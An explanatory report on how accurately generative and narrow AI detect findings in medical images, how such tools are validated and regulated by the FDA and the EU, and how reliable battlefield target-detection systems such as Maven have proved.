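Lotfinia and colleagues tested how models answer without the X-ray by replacing every image with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the image said "no" to every question they answered about whether a finding was present. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer most questions when shown the cat, which is much safer than answering "no".

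Kale and Bajwa found signs that a model can hold information about a collapse and still answer that there is none. They trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of the two failing models. When given one X-ray with a collapse and one without, the classifier scored the one with the collapse higher 72% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 75% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Some of the relevant information had therefore reached the language model without changing its answer. The researchers do not know why.

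With common findings, models can make the opposite error and report something that is not there. In *HalluCXR*, models invented lung opacities at a rate of 29.6% and fluid around the lung at 28.2%, but they omitted 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs. Only 21 of the 856 X-rays showed a collapsed lung. Some prompts asked about a single named finding, which may have inflated the omission rates.

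A model can also easily skip a finding when it writes a free-text report. Lingshu found 67% and 86% of collapsed lungs in the two datasets that Kale and Bajwa used, where the question named the disease. In the study by Lim and colleagues, where it wrote a report without such a question, it found none of the nine. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but the small sample alone can't explain such a large gap.

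A model can base its draft report on the clinical note rather than the image. GPT-4o diagnosed most emergency abdominal cases correctly when given the patient's details, but when Tanyeri and colleagues removed those details, 72% of the findings it listed were wrong even in the easy cases. A note that mentions fever and a cough makes a model more likely to report pneumonia, which helps if the patient has it. But if the patient also has a collapsed lung that nobody suspected, a model relying on the note could leave it out.

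### Errors made before anyone reads the scan

Generative software can also alter the image itself. A PET scan shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. A lower dose of tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but produces a noisier picture, which hospitals can clean up with software. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the software has to pick a plausible version. It may smooth away a real tumour or turn a patch of noise into what looks like a tumour.

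*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position paper also known as the DREAM report, proposes separate terms for these errors. A hallucination is a realistic abnormality or artefact that the software has added. An illusion misrepresents something real, for example by erasing a lesion or shifting brightness uniformly. A delusion is an implausible large-scale error, such as an extra organ. This definition of hallucination is narrower than the usual one for text, but the distinction is useful because a test for added lesions may not detect erased ones.

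Generative AI can produce false lesions in cleaned-up PET scans and false blood-flow patterns in heart scans. In one example, a PET image generated from an MRI scan showed too much glucose uptake in part of the brain, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a patient with suspected Alzheimer's disease. Blood flow and metabolism can change before anatomy does, so an MRI scan may lack the information that a PET scan would provide.

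Differences between training data and new patients are a major cause of errors. Software trained on many scans with liver tumours may add a tumour to an image of a healthy liver, and software trained mainly on scans of healthy people may misrepresent a rare disease. Random noise, poor instructions and weak recognition of anatomy also contribute. Even with good data, several models can fit the training images equally well and still disagree about a new patient.

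If a full-dose scan of the same patient exists, researchers can compare it with the generated image to look for hallucinations. One method, the hallucination index, adds noise to the full-dose scan until its signal-to-noise ratio matches that of the generated image, then measures how far apart the two images' distributions of values are. Without such a scan, software can compare the model's internal numbers for the new image with those for images known to be free of hallucinations. A large distance may indicate a hallucination, but the method works only within one model. Experts can also mark suspicious areas with a box, a short description and a severity score, though Xia and colleagues warn that even experienced readers may miss a hallucination without a reference image.

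Averaging several runs can remove invented details that change from run to run, but not errors the model makes every time. Keeping the original data lets radiologists check a doubtful lesion against it. This helps less with an erased lesion, because nothing in the cleaned-up image prompts them to check.

People can also forge or alter images, which *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate risk from model error. Even a perfectly accurate model would report a fake tumour in a forged scan, so hospitals need ways to confirm where an image came from and whether anyone has changed it. The review found little evidence so far linking medical deepfakes to patient harm.

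### Different scanners, hospitals and patients

A model's error rate can change from one hospital to another. The brain-bleed detector that Pettet and colleagues audited detected a different share of the bleeds in scans from Britain, Sweden and India. Differences in scanners, patients and bleed size could all contribute.

Models may also learn clues that have little to do with the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues cite studies in which medical classifiers used scanner artefacts and image features correlated with race. With collapsed lungs, the clue may be a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Kale and Bajwa's classifier for Lingshu ranked 79% of pairs correctly on one dataset, but only 60% when they excluded X-rays with a visible drain. The 60% is based on only 92 positive images. The classifier scored 85% on collapses that radiologists had outlined, so drains probably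 don't explain all of its performance. But a model that relies on drains to recognise collapsed lungs misses patients who still need treatment.

The evidence on age and sex is mixed. Kale and Bajwa gave each sex and each of three age groups the same number of X-rays with and without every finding, so that differences in disease rates could not be mistaken for bias. They found no significant gap in performance, and their test could probably have detected a gap of about five percentage points. Lim and colleagues also saw similar trends across sex and age groups. However, Kale and Bajwa cite an audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) that found chest X-ray algorithms underdiagnosed patients in under-served groups.

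These results can be consistent, because matching the cases shows whether a model treats similar images alike, but in a real hospital one group may have more of the diseases that the model misses. A model can also do equally badly for both sexes, as Qwen2.5-VL did when it missed every collapsed lung. Kale and Bajwa did not test for differences between ethnic groups.

### A small pneumothorax, from image to patient

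In an invented case, a cyclist arrives at an emergency department with a broken wrist and a sore chest. The doctor orders a chest X-ray and asks about broken ribs. The X-ray shows a thin line near the top of the right lung, the edge of a small pneumothorax. The model drafts a report saying that the ribs are intact and the lungs are clear. A busy radiologist checks the ribs, glances at the lungs and signs the report.

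Surgeons then operate on the wrist under general anaesthetic. The ventilator pushes air through the leak in the lung, the trapped air presses on the heart, and the patient's blood pressure falls. The anaesthetist has minutes to recognise the cause and release the air. A safeguard could have caught the error at each earlier stage.

| Stage | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the X-ray | Staff repeat a poor image and keep the unprocessed version | The line is faint even in a good image |
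| Drafting | Software asks the model about each urgent finding by name | Some models answer "no" every time |
| Separate alert | A narrow detector checks the image itself | It may miss small collapses |
| Review | The radiologist searches the lungs before opening the draft | Time is short, or the draft comes first |
| Text check | Software looks for contradictions in the signed report | The report is consistent but wrong |
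| Treatment | The doctor examines the chest and questions the report | A small collapse may cause few signs |
| Before surgery | The anaesthetist asks about the chest injury | The signed report rules out a problem |

Checking a report's text can catch other mistakes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates in radiology reports at up to 15 to 20% under heavy workloads. Software can catch a report that mentions the left lung in one place and the right in another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises staff to check every number, side and comparison in a draft against the original records. The cyclist's draft contains none of these, so it would pass a text check.

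The alert has to be based on the image rather than the draft report. The Northwestern alert program searched the drafts, so it could not flag a collapsed lung that was missing from the draft.

Detectors and radiologists also struggle to spot small lung collapses, so adding them as safeguards may help less than it would if their errors were independent. If the draft, the detector and the radiologist each miss 20% of collapses, all three together miss only 0.8% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they all miss the same faint ones. The emergency doctor has evidence that doesn't depend on the X-ray, because the cyclist has chest pain that the report doesn't explain.

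## How is generative AI for medical imaging validated?

Before a hospital lets software draft its X-ray reports, it needs to know how often the software and the radiologist together will miss a collapsed lung. No single study can establish that. Researchers define what the tool is for, decide how to determine the right answer, and test the tool on images from other hospitals. They then have radiologists use it in an experiment, run it on live cases without showing clinicians the output, compare it with normal care in a trial, and keep measuring its performance after release. Most published studies of generative models test them only on archived images.

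### From a fixed purpose to a silent trial

A tool's intended use specifies which images it reads, which patients they come from, who uses the output and for what. For example, a tool might draft reports on adult chest X-rays from emergency departments for a radiologist to edit and sign. The intended use determines which cases belong in the test and which errors count, so nobody can tell whether a test was relevant without it. Generative tools easily go beyond their intended use, for example by recommending a treatment.

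The reference standard is the source of the answers that testers treat as correct. The easiest to obtain is the original radiologist's report, which contains that radiologist's mistakes. A panel of radiologists removes some individual mistakes but may still miss a faint sign of a collapsed lung, and a model that finds it is then marked wrong for a false alarm. A CT scan on the same day, which Lim and colleagues used, shows collapsed lungs that aren't visible on an X-ray. However, doctors order CT scans mainly for patients they are worried about, so the results may not apply to other patients.

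Next, researchers test the frozen tool on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. This can reveal whether the tool depends on one hospital's scanners or habits. Such a test exposed MedScope-4B's failure on collapsed lungs. Success at three new hospitals makes success at a fourth more likely but does not guarantee it. A hospital testing a commercial foundation model may not know which images are new to the model, because suppliers rarely list their training data.

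A reader study tests radiologists and the tool together. Radiologists interpret the same cases with and without AI, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the images. The analysis has to account for differences between radiologists as well as between cases, because five radiologists reading 200 images each do not produce 1,000 independent results. If the tool drafts reports, the study must include enough incorrect drafts to measure how often radiologists correct them. Even a good reader study differs from normal work, because participants know they are being assessed, see far more disease than in a normal shift, and are not interrupted by calls about other patients.

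In a silent trial, the tool processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Huang and colleagues tested their alerts for collapsed lungs this way at Northwestern. Live cases include poor images and missing files, and the condition occurs at its real base rate, so the trial gives a realistic estimate of the share of alerts that are false. The radiologists' reports also stay independent of the AI, which makes them a fairer reference standard. But a silent trial can't show whether the alerts would change anyone's treatment or whether radiologists would come to rely on the tool.

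### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial can show what happens when clinicians use the tool on real patients. One of the strongest examples in imaging is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It tested Transpara, a narrow detector, so its results are not direct evidence about generative AI.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four screening sites to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring images.

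| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. That could still be a poor result if the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone, so the researchers chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, including tumours that the radiologists missed.

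In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate at most 20% higher than in the control group. The whole interval lies below that limit, so the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse by this standard, but the trial did not prove that it prevents interval cancers. Harmless cancers could also account for part of the gain in sensitivity, which here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

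MASAI tested one version of one product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure deaths. Its strength is that it compared complete procedures, including the decision to have only one radiologist read most mammograms.

Researchers could test report drafting similarly, by randomly assigning X-rays to be reported with or without a draft, then counting the serious findings that doctors discovered later. The main obstacle is time, because MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results, and a supplier may replace a general model several times in that period. A hospital could keep the same version throughout the trial, but it would then forgo any improvements.

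### How to score a free-text report

MASAI could count cancers. To evaluate a draft report, researchers first have to turn its text into something they can count.

The simplest scores measure how many words a draft shares with a radiologist's report. Suppose the radiologist wrote the first of these invented sentences and the model wrote the second:

- "Heart size is normal and there is a pneumothorax."
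- "Heart size is normal and there is no pneumothorax."

Eight of the nine words match, an overlap of 89%. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. The draft matches 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 runs of four, and the geometric mean of these fractions gives a BLEU score of 0.75 out of 1. A correct draft such as "Cardiac silhouette unremarkable; air surrounds the collapsed lung" would score 0, because it shares no words with the radiologist's sentence. A model can therefore score well by imitating a radiologist's style, even when it gets the diagnosis wrong.

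Software that extracts clinical findings avoids this mistake. CheXbert, for example, labels each of 14 items as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in a report. Comparing the labels for the two reports would show that the draft got the pneumothorax wrong. But if the other 13 items matched, average agreement would still be 93%, so researchers need to publish the results for each finding. The labels also omit a finding's side and size. Other tools extract the relations between words, such as "right" and "pneumothorax", and can catch some of these errors.

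A language model can also act as the grader. GREEN has a model compare the draft with the radiologist's report, count the findings that match and list the errors. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A draft with four correct findings that omits a collapsed lung scores 4/5, or 0.8. It would score the same if it had instead omitted a less dangerous but still significant finding, which is the problem that CRIMSON's weights address. Model graders can match different wordings of the same finding, but a grader that reads only the draft and the radiologist's report cannot tell which is right when they disagree. If the radiologist missed the collapsed lung and the draft mentions it, the grader counts it as an invented finding.

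Developers like using models to grade draft reports because radiologists' time is expensive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, suggests having people grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then using those grades to train a model that grades the rest. It describes auditing such a grader against acceptance rates above 95%. That target is too weak for rare errors. If 1% of drafts omit something urgent, a grader that missed every one of those omissions could still agree with radiologists on 99% of drafts. The audit needs to include many drafts with known serious omissions and report the grader's results on them separately.

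Radiologists who compare the draft report with the image remain the best judges. They can count each type of error and rate the harm, as in several studies of draft reports. But this is slow, and radiologists disagree with each other, as they did in the evaluation of Harrison.Rad 1. Studies that use them as judges should therefore hide which reports came from a model, include reports written by people, and publish how often the judges disagreed.

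### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices. The paper grew out of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting at which leaders from the American College of Radiology presented radiologists' views. The FDA's web page for the paper says it is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), says that many people had expected draft guidance and that formal policy may be months or years away.

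The agency starts with risk, which it would judge by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The table lists the four levels of activity, with invented examples from imaging.

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't direct action | A draft lists "small right pneumothorax" |
| Information that directs action | The draft adds "insert a chest drain now" |
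| Action under a clinician's supervision | Software prepares an order for a CT scan and a doctor approves it |
| Fully autonomous action | Software signs the reports on normal X-rays and no radiologist looks at them |

According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples include low-risk advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy and high-risk advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. A draft report that a radiologist edits would probably rank low for independence but could still rank high for consequences, since a false "lungs are clear" finding can lead to a patient's death.

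The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evaluating generative devices before release. Doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice, although nobody tests them on every case they might meet. The range of possible inputs and outputs for a generative device may also be too large to test, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA would have the manufacturer test the finished product in the form that hospitals will use, not just the underlying foundation model.

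The first stage would be benchmarking, or running the product on large sets of test cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and expressing uncertainty correctly. Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, handling measurements, and communication. Two test whether results hold across patient groups and when the same case is repeated or reworded, and one covers software that plans and carries out several steps. Refusing too many legitimate requests and answering requests outside the intended use would both count as failures. Whoever judges the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

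The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

- a test on past patients' data
- a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- sessions with actors who play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised one

The amount of evidence needed would depend on the product's risk, and not every product would need a prospective study. Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel's consensus or with a typical practising clinician.

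In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also identifies a more basic gap, which is that manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from a product's specification, but the FDA does not discuss how to specify software whose output varies. For report drafting, someone would have to decide in advance how many missed collapses are acceptable, and the paper offers no method for deciding.

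The comparison with doctors is also weak because models' abilities can be more uneven. A radiologist who can spot subtle pneumonia can almost certainly recognise a large collapsed lung, but one model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, recognised most cases of infiltration and no collapsed lungs. Benchmarks of broad "clinical knowledge" may therefore reveal little about how well a model detects a particular finding.

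### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the monitoring options: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for a decline in performance.

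Innolitics strongly favours this exchange. A study done months before release measures one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also has a commercial interest in the exchange, because it would save money for manufacturers, who are its customers. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen. The FDA has accepted the idea in earlier guidance for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it. She adds that some of the proposed controls after release may require new legal powers.

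Accepting weaker evidence before release makes most sense for errors that come to light in routine care. If a draft report puts a chest drain on the wrong side, the radiologist or ward staff will often notice. A missed nodule may not be discovered for a year, and by then the tool may have drafted hundreds of thousands of reports. For such errors, weaker evidence means that patients bear the risk until someone discovers the problem.

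Suppliers' updates to foundation models complicate both kinds of evidence. The FDA is considering what to require for such updates, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to formal permission before the change takes effect. One option between these is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes expected changes and the tests they must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. This works only if the manufacturer knows that the model has changed. Innolitics recommends contracts that fix the model version and require notice of updates, and it has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced ones. A nightly test would detect a large change in performance on common findings but could easily miss a small one on rare findings.

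Suppliers could also voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" with information such as the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information.

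Congress may settle some of these questions first. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period ended on 19 October. It drew more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the submissions came from patients, health-care providers and medical technology firms.

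Responsibility was one point of dispute. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a fair argument for testing before release, when only the developer can see the model's design and full test results. After release, the hospital has information the developer lacks, including later scans and the patient's outcome, so it can't leave monitoring entirely to the developer.

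The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but finds no consistent way to place a product on either. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, wants objective criteria and worked examples, without which two companies could classify similar products differently. It also fears that sudden jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design products around a category boundary instead of the actual risk.

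The Chamber rejects the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use, with a statement of where the product is reliable and where it isn't. The evidence from chest X-rays supports the Chamber on this point, although business groups have an interest in lighter rules. The Chamber also asks the FDA to explain when a silent trial is sufficient. For report drafting, a silent trial alone would not test the main risk, that a radiologist signs a wrong draft.

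### Clearance and breakthrough designation

An FDA clearance and a breakthrough designation mean different things, though companies announce them in similar press releases. A clearance means the FDA has found a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the company may sell it for the stated use. A breakthrough designation means the FDA has judged that a product might diagnose or treat a serious condition more effectively than existing options. It gives the company closer contact with FDA staff and priority review, but doesn't allow the company to sell the product. A designation is therefore not evidence that the product's error rate has been validated.

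In September 2026 the FDA cleared a detector by DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet. It uses a foundation model but does not write reports. Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai have breakthrough designations for software that drafts reports. As far as is publicly known, by early November the FDA had not cleared any system that drafts full radiology reports from images.

The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. The protocol limits what the model can decide, and testers can check the protocol like ordinary software, but a model that drafts reports has no fixed protocol to check.

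The rules for narrow detectors could loosen. In February 2026, the American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a petition to exempt radiology software for detection and triage from premarket notification, the procedure that leads to most clearances.

### European rules

The European Union has no central agency like the FDA for medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of higher-risk products to satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government to assess devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to at least class IIa. It belongs to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that drafts X-ray reports could fall into any of these classes, depending on its intended use. The manufacturer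 must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after release. Like the FDA's general standard, the regulation sets no universal minimum sensitivity.

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. For high-risk AI, the Act adds requirements for training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation applies to medical AI in the meantime.

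Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical information, including the models' capabilities and limits, to companies that build products on them, whereas the master file in the FDA's discussion paper on foundation models would be voluntary. A hospital would not learn from either arrangement how often a particular product misses a collapsed lung.

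### Monitoring after release

A hospital can start by counting the findings in its draft reports. Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 chest X-rays a week and the drafts normally report 100 collapsed lungs. If that number falls to 50 after an update, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a hospital that takes 500 X-rays a week, a drop from five to two or three could easily be due to chance, so small hospitals need to pool their data.

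The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. Participating sites send in the AI's results, information from the radiologists' reports, and details of the scanner and patient. The registry measures how often the AI and the radiologist agree, and each site can compare its figures with those of others. If agreement drops at one site or with one type of scanner, staff know where to look for the cause.

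Agreement is easiest to interpret for a narrow detector, whose output can be compared with a report the radiologist wrote independently. When a tool drafts reports, its draft is compared with a signed report that began as that same draft. If both leave out a collapsed lung, the registry records agreement. The tool could even seem to improve because radiologists had stopped correcting it.

A better check is to have other radiologists read a random sample of images without seeing the AI's draft, similar to the clinician reviews the FDA is considering. Because serious findings are rare, the sample should include extra images from patients more likely to have them, such as those who had a CT scan or returned to the hospital within days. A hospital could also withhold the draft for a small random share of X-rays to keep comparing aided with unaided work and to see whether radiologists' own skills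 are declining.

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in routine use, the American Hospital Association wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk products and cited a lack of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff. AdvaMed, a trade group for device manufacturers, opposed universal requirements and argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms", MedTech Dive reported. Those rules can work well for a device that stays the same until its manufacturer changes it, but they are less suited to a product whose supplier can replace the model overnight, used in a hospital that learns of a missed collapse only when the patient returns.

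## How accurately does AI identify threats on a battlefield?

The public evidence on battlefield detection consists of a few percentages, mostly quoted by officials or journalists without details of the tests. Hospitals, by contrast, can eventually count the collapsed lungs that their software missed. In the best-known battlefield comparison, reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The public figures mainly concern narrow detectors, which handle only some of the steps between collecting sensor data and carrying out a strike.

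### From sensor to decision

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, removing those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units, and firing. The table follows a fictional missile launcher through this process up to the commander's decision.

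| Step | What happens | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photographs a road where the launcher is parked | None needed |
| Detection | Software marks a vehicle-sized object | Narrow detector |
| Identification | Software labels it "launcher" and an analyst checks the label | Narrow detector |
| Combination | Staff compare it with radio intercepts and earlier reports | Data software, with a language model to search and summarise |
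| Ranking | Staff place it above or below other targets | Language model, according to some reports |
| Decision | A commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for another look | None, though a language model may draft supporting text |

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Katrina Manson says that language models sped up the steps leading to a decision about targets in Iran but did not find the targets themselves. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Neither account gives an error rate for these later steps, and detecting targets accurately would not make up for ranking them badly.

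Developers often separate detection from identification. Unmanned Systems Technology describes how Sightline Intelligence, which makes software for both tasks, does this. The detector is tuned to miss very little, so it marks anything that might matter. A classifier then identifies each marked object. Simple rules discard objects that are the wrong size or move implausibly. Another check rejects objects that look unlike anything in the training data, so that the classifier does not give them a label that doesn't fit.

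Threats can be missed at each step of the identification process. In a hypothetical example, if sensors photograph 80% of launchers, the detector marks 60% of those and analysts confirm 90% of the marked ones, only 43% of all launchers are confirmed. The whole process therefore identifies a smaller share of launchers than the detector's accuracy alone would suggest.

Some targets are chosen without a detector. A strike on a headquarters, for example, can rely on coordinates from a database, and the building may have changed use since it was recorded, as preliminary findings suggest happened with the school in Minab.

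### What the 60% figure means

The comparison between soldiers and Maven comes from a Bloomberg article. York (2024), in *NYT*, a summary for the Kyiv Independent, describes the task as identifying a tank in various types of imagery. Soldiers succeeded 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%, but Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Military Times cites the same article for Maven's accuracy on objects in general, and puts it below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. York's version is more specific and safer to rely on. Maven's accuracy on other targets, such as lorry-mounted launchers, may be much higher or lower than its accuracy on tanks.

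If York's description is right, the 60% is a sensitivity, and an analyst also needs to know how often Maven labels something else as a tank. Two detectors could both be described as "60% accurate" even if their false alarm rates were very different. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank, about 6% of the alarms would be real at a specificity of 99%, compared with 86% at 99.99%.

None of these accounts gives the number of images tested. If the test had included 100 tanks, the 95% confidence interval around 60% would be roughly 50 to 70%, and the difference from the soldiers' 84% would probably be real, but with 20 tanks it could be due to chance.

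The figures are also old. War on the Rocks calls them the most recent test data available to the public and points out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. Suppliers have had more than two years to retrain their detectors, so a 2024 score is weak evidence of how accurate the detectors are in 2026 and of whether the problem has been fixed.

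### Detectors and analysts together

A detector's low score may matter less if analysts check its output. In October 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a test described by Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on AI targeting. The AI alone scored 44% and humans alone about 85%. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they scored above 95%, and the work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

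This is the best public argument for using an imperfect detector, but it depends on what the percentages measure. The magazine calls the first two figures "precision", which technically means positive predictive value, the share of marked objects that are real targets. Suppose the software marked 100 objects and 44 were real targets. If analysts confirmed 40 of those and wrongly confirmed two of the other 56, just over 95% of the confirmed objects would be real. That would be a very good result for false alarms, but it wouldn't show how many targets the software never marked.

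If the 44% was instead the share of real targets that the software found, analysts who checked only the places it flagged could not have found 95% of all targets. Either they also searched elsewhere or the 95% measures something different. O'Callaghan was describing his own programme at a public event, and the magazine gives no sample size. The time saved is easier to believe than the exact gain in accuracy, because the software spared analysts from searching 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves.

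Software and people also miss different things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes a raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

### New terrain, snow and camouflage

Early accounts of Maven's accuracy appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into its first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong, and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Both accounts could be true if the 80% refers to the share of real objects the algorithm found. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises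 100 false alarms has 80% sensitivity, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

Using the algorithms in a new place was a larger problem. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks and objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they could not be used to check whether a strike had worked.

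The scores recovered after the US military collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. According to Kraus, by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, including 267 in one day. That shows the system had become useful, but not how many of the 267 the detector had labelled correctly. Tanks lined up on a road are easier to photograph and label than tanks under trees, so the retraining may have helped most with the easiest targets.

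Soldiers sometimes notice when an algorithm becomes less accurate. Probasco describes an exercise in which users saw the algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Users can catch visible mistakes such as wrong labels this way, but they can overlook a missed tank as easily as an omission in a draft X-ray report.

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's account of its own experience, not of Maven, and it isn't backed by a published test. But Matviyuk sells this technology, so he has little reason to understate how well it works. He leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, but thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets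 that aren't hidden. Many of Iran's fixed military sites may be less hidden than positions on the Ukrainian front.

The same difficulty exists at sea. In 2023 the US military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it has shown General Caine an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones she investigated. She blames algorithms that arrived late, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so image recognition was only part of the problem.

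Some planners would accept a less accurate detector at sea than in a city. If civilian ships have left an area and almost everything in it is hostile, most alarms will be correct even if the software can't tell one ship from another. This reasoning fails if a fishing boat has stayed behind or if the attacker's own ships are in the area.

### Can a vision-language model search a satellite image?

One attraction of a vision-language model is that a user can describe a new launcher to it in words, whereas a detector needs labelled pictures of the launcher before it can find one. None of the Maven percentages measures how well a model finds objects from such descriptions.

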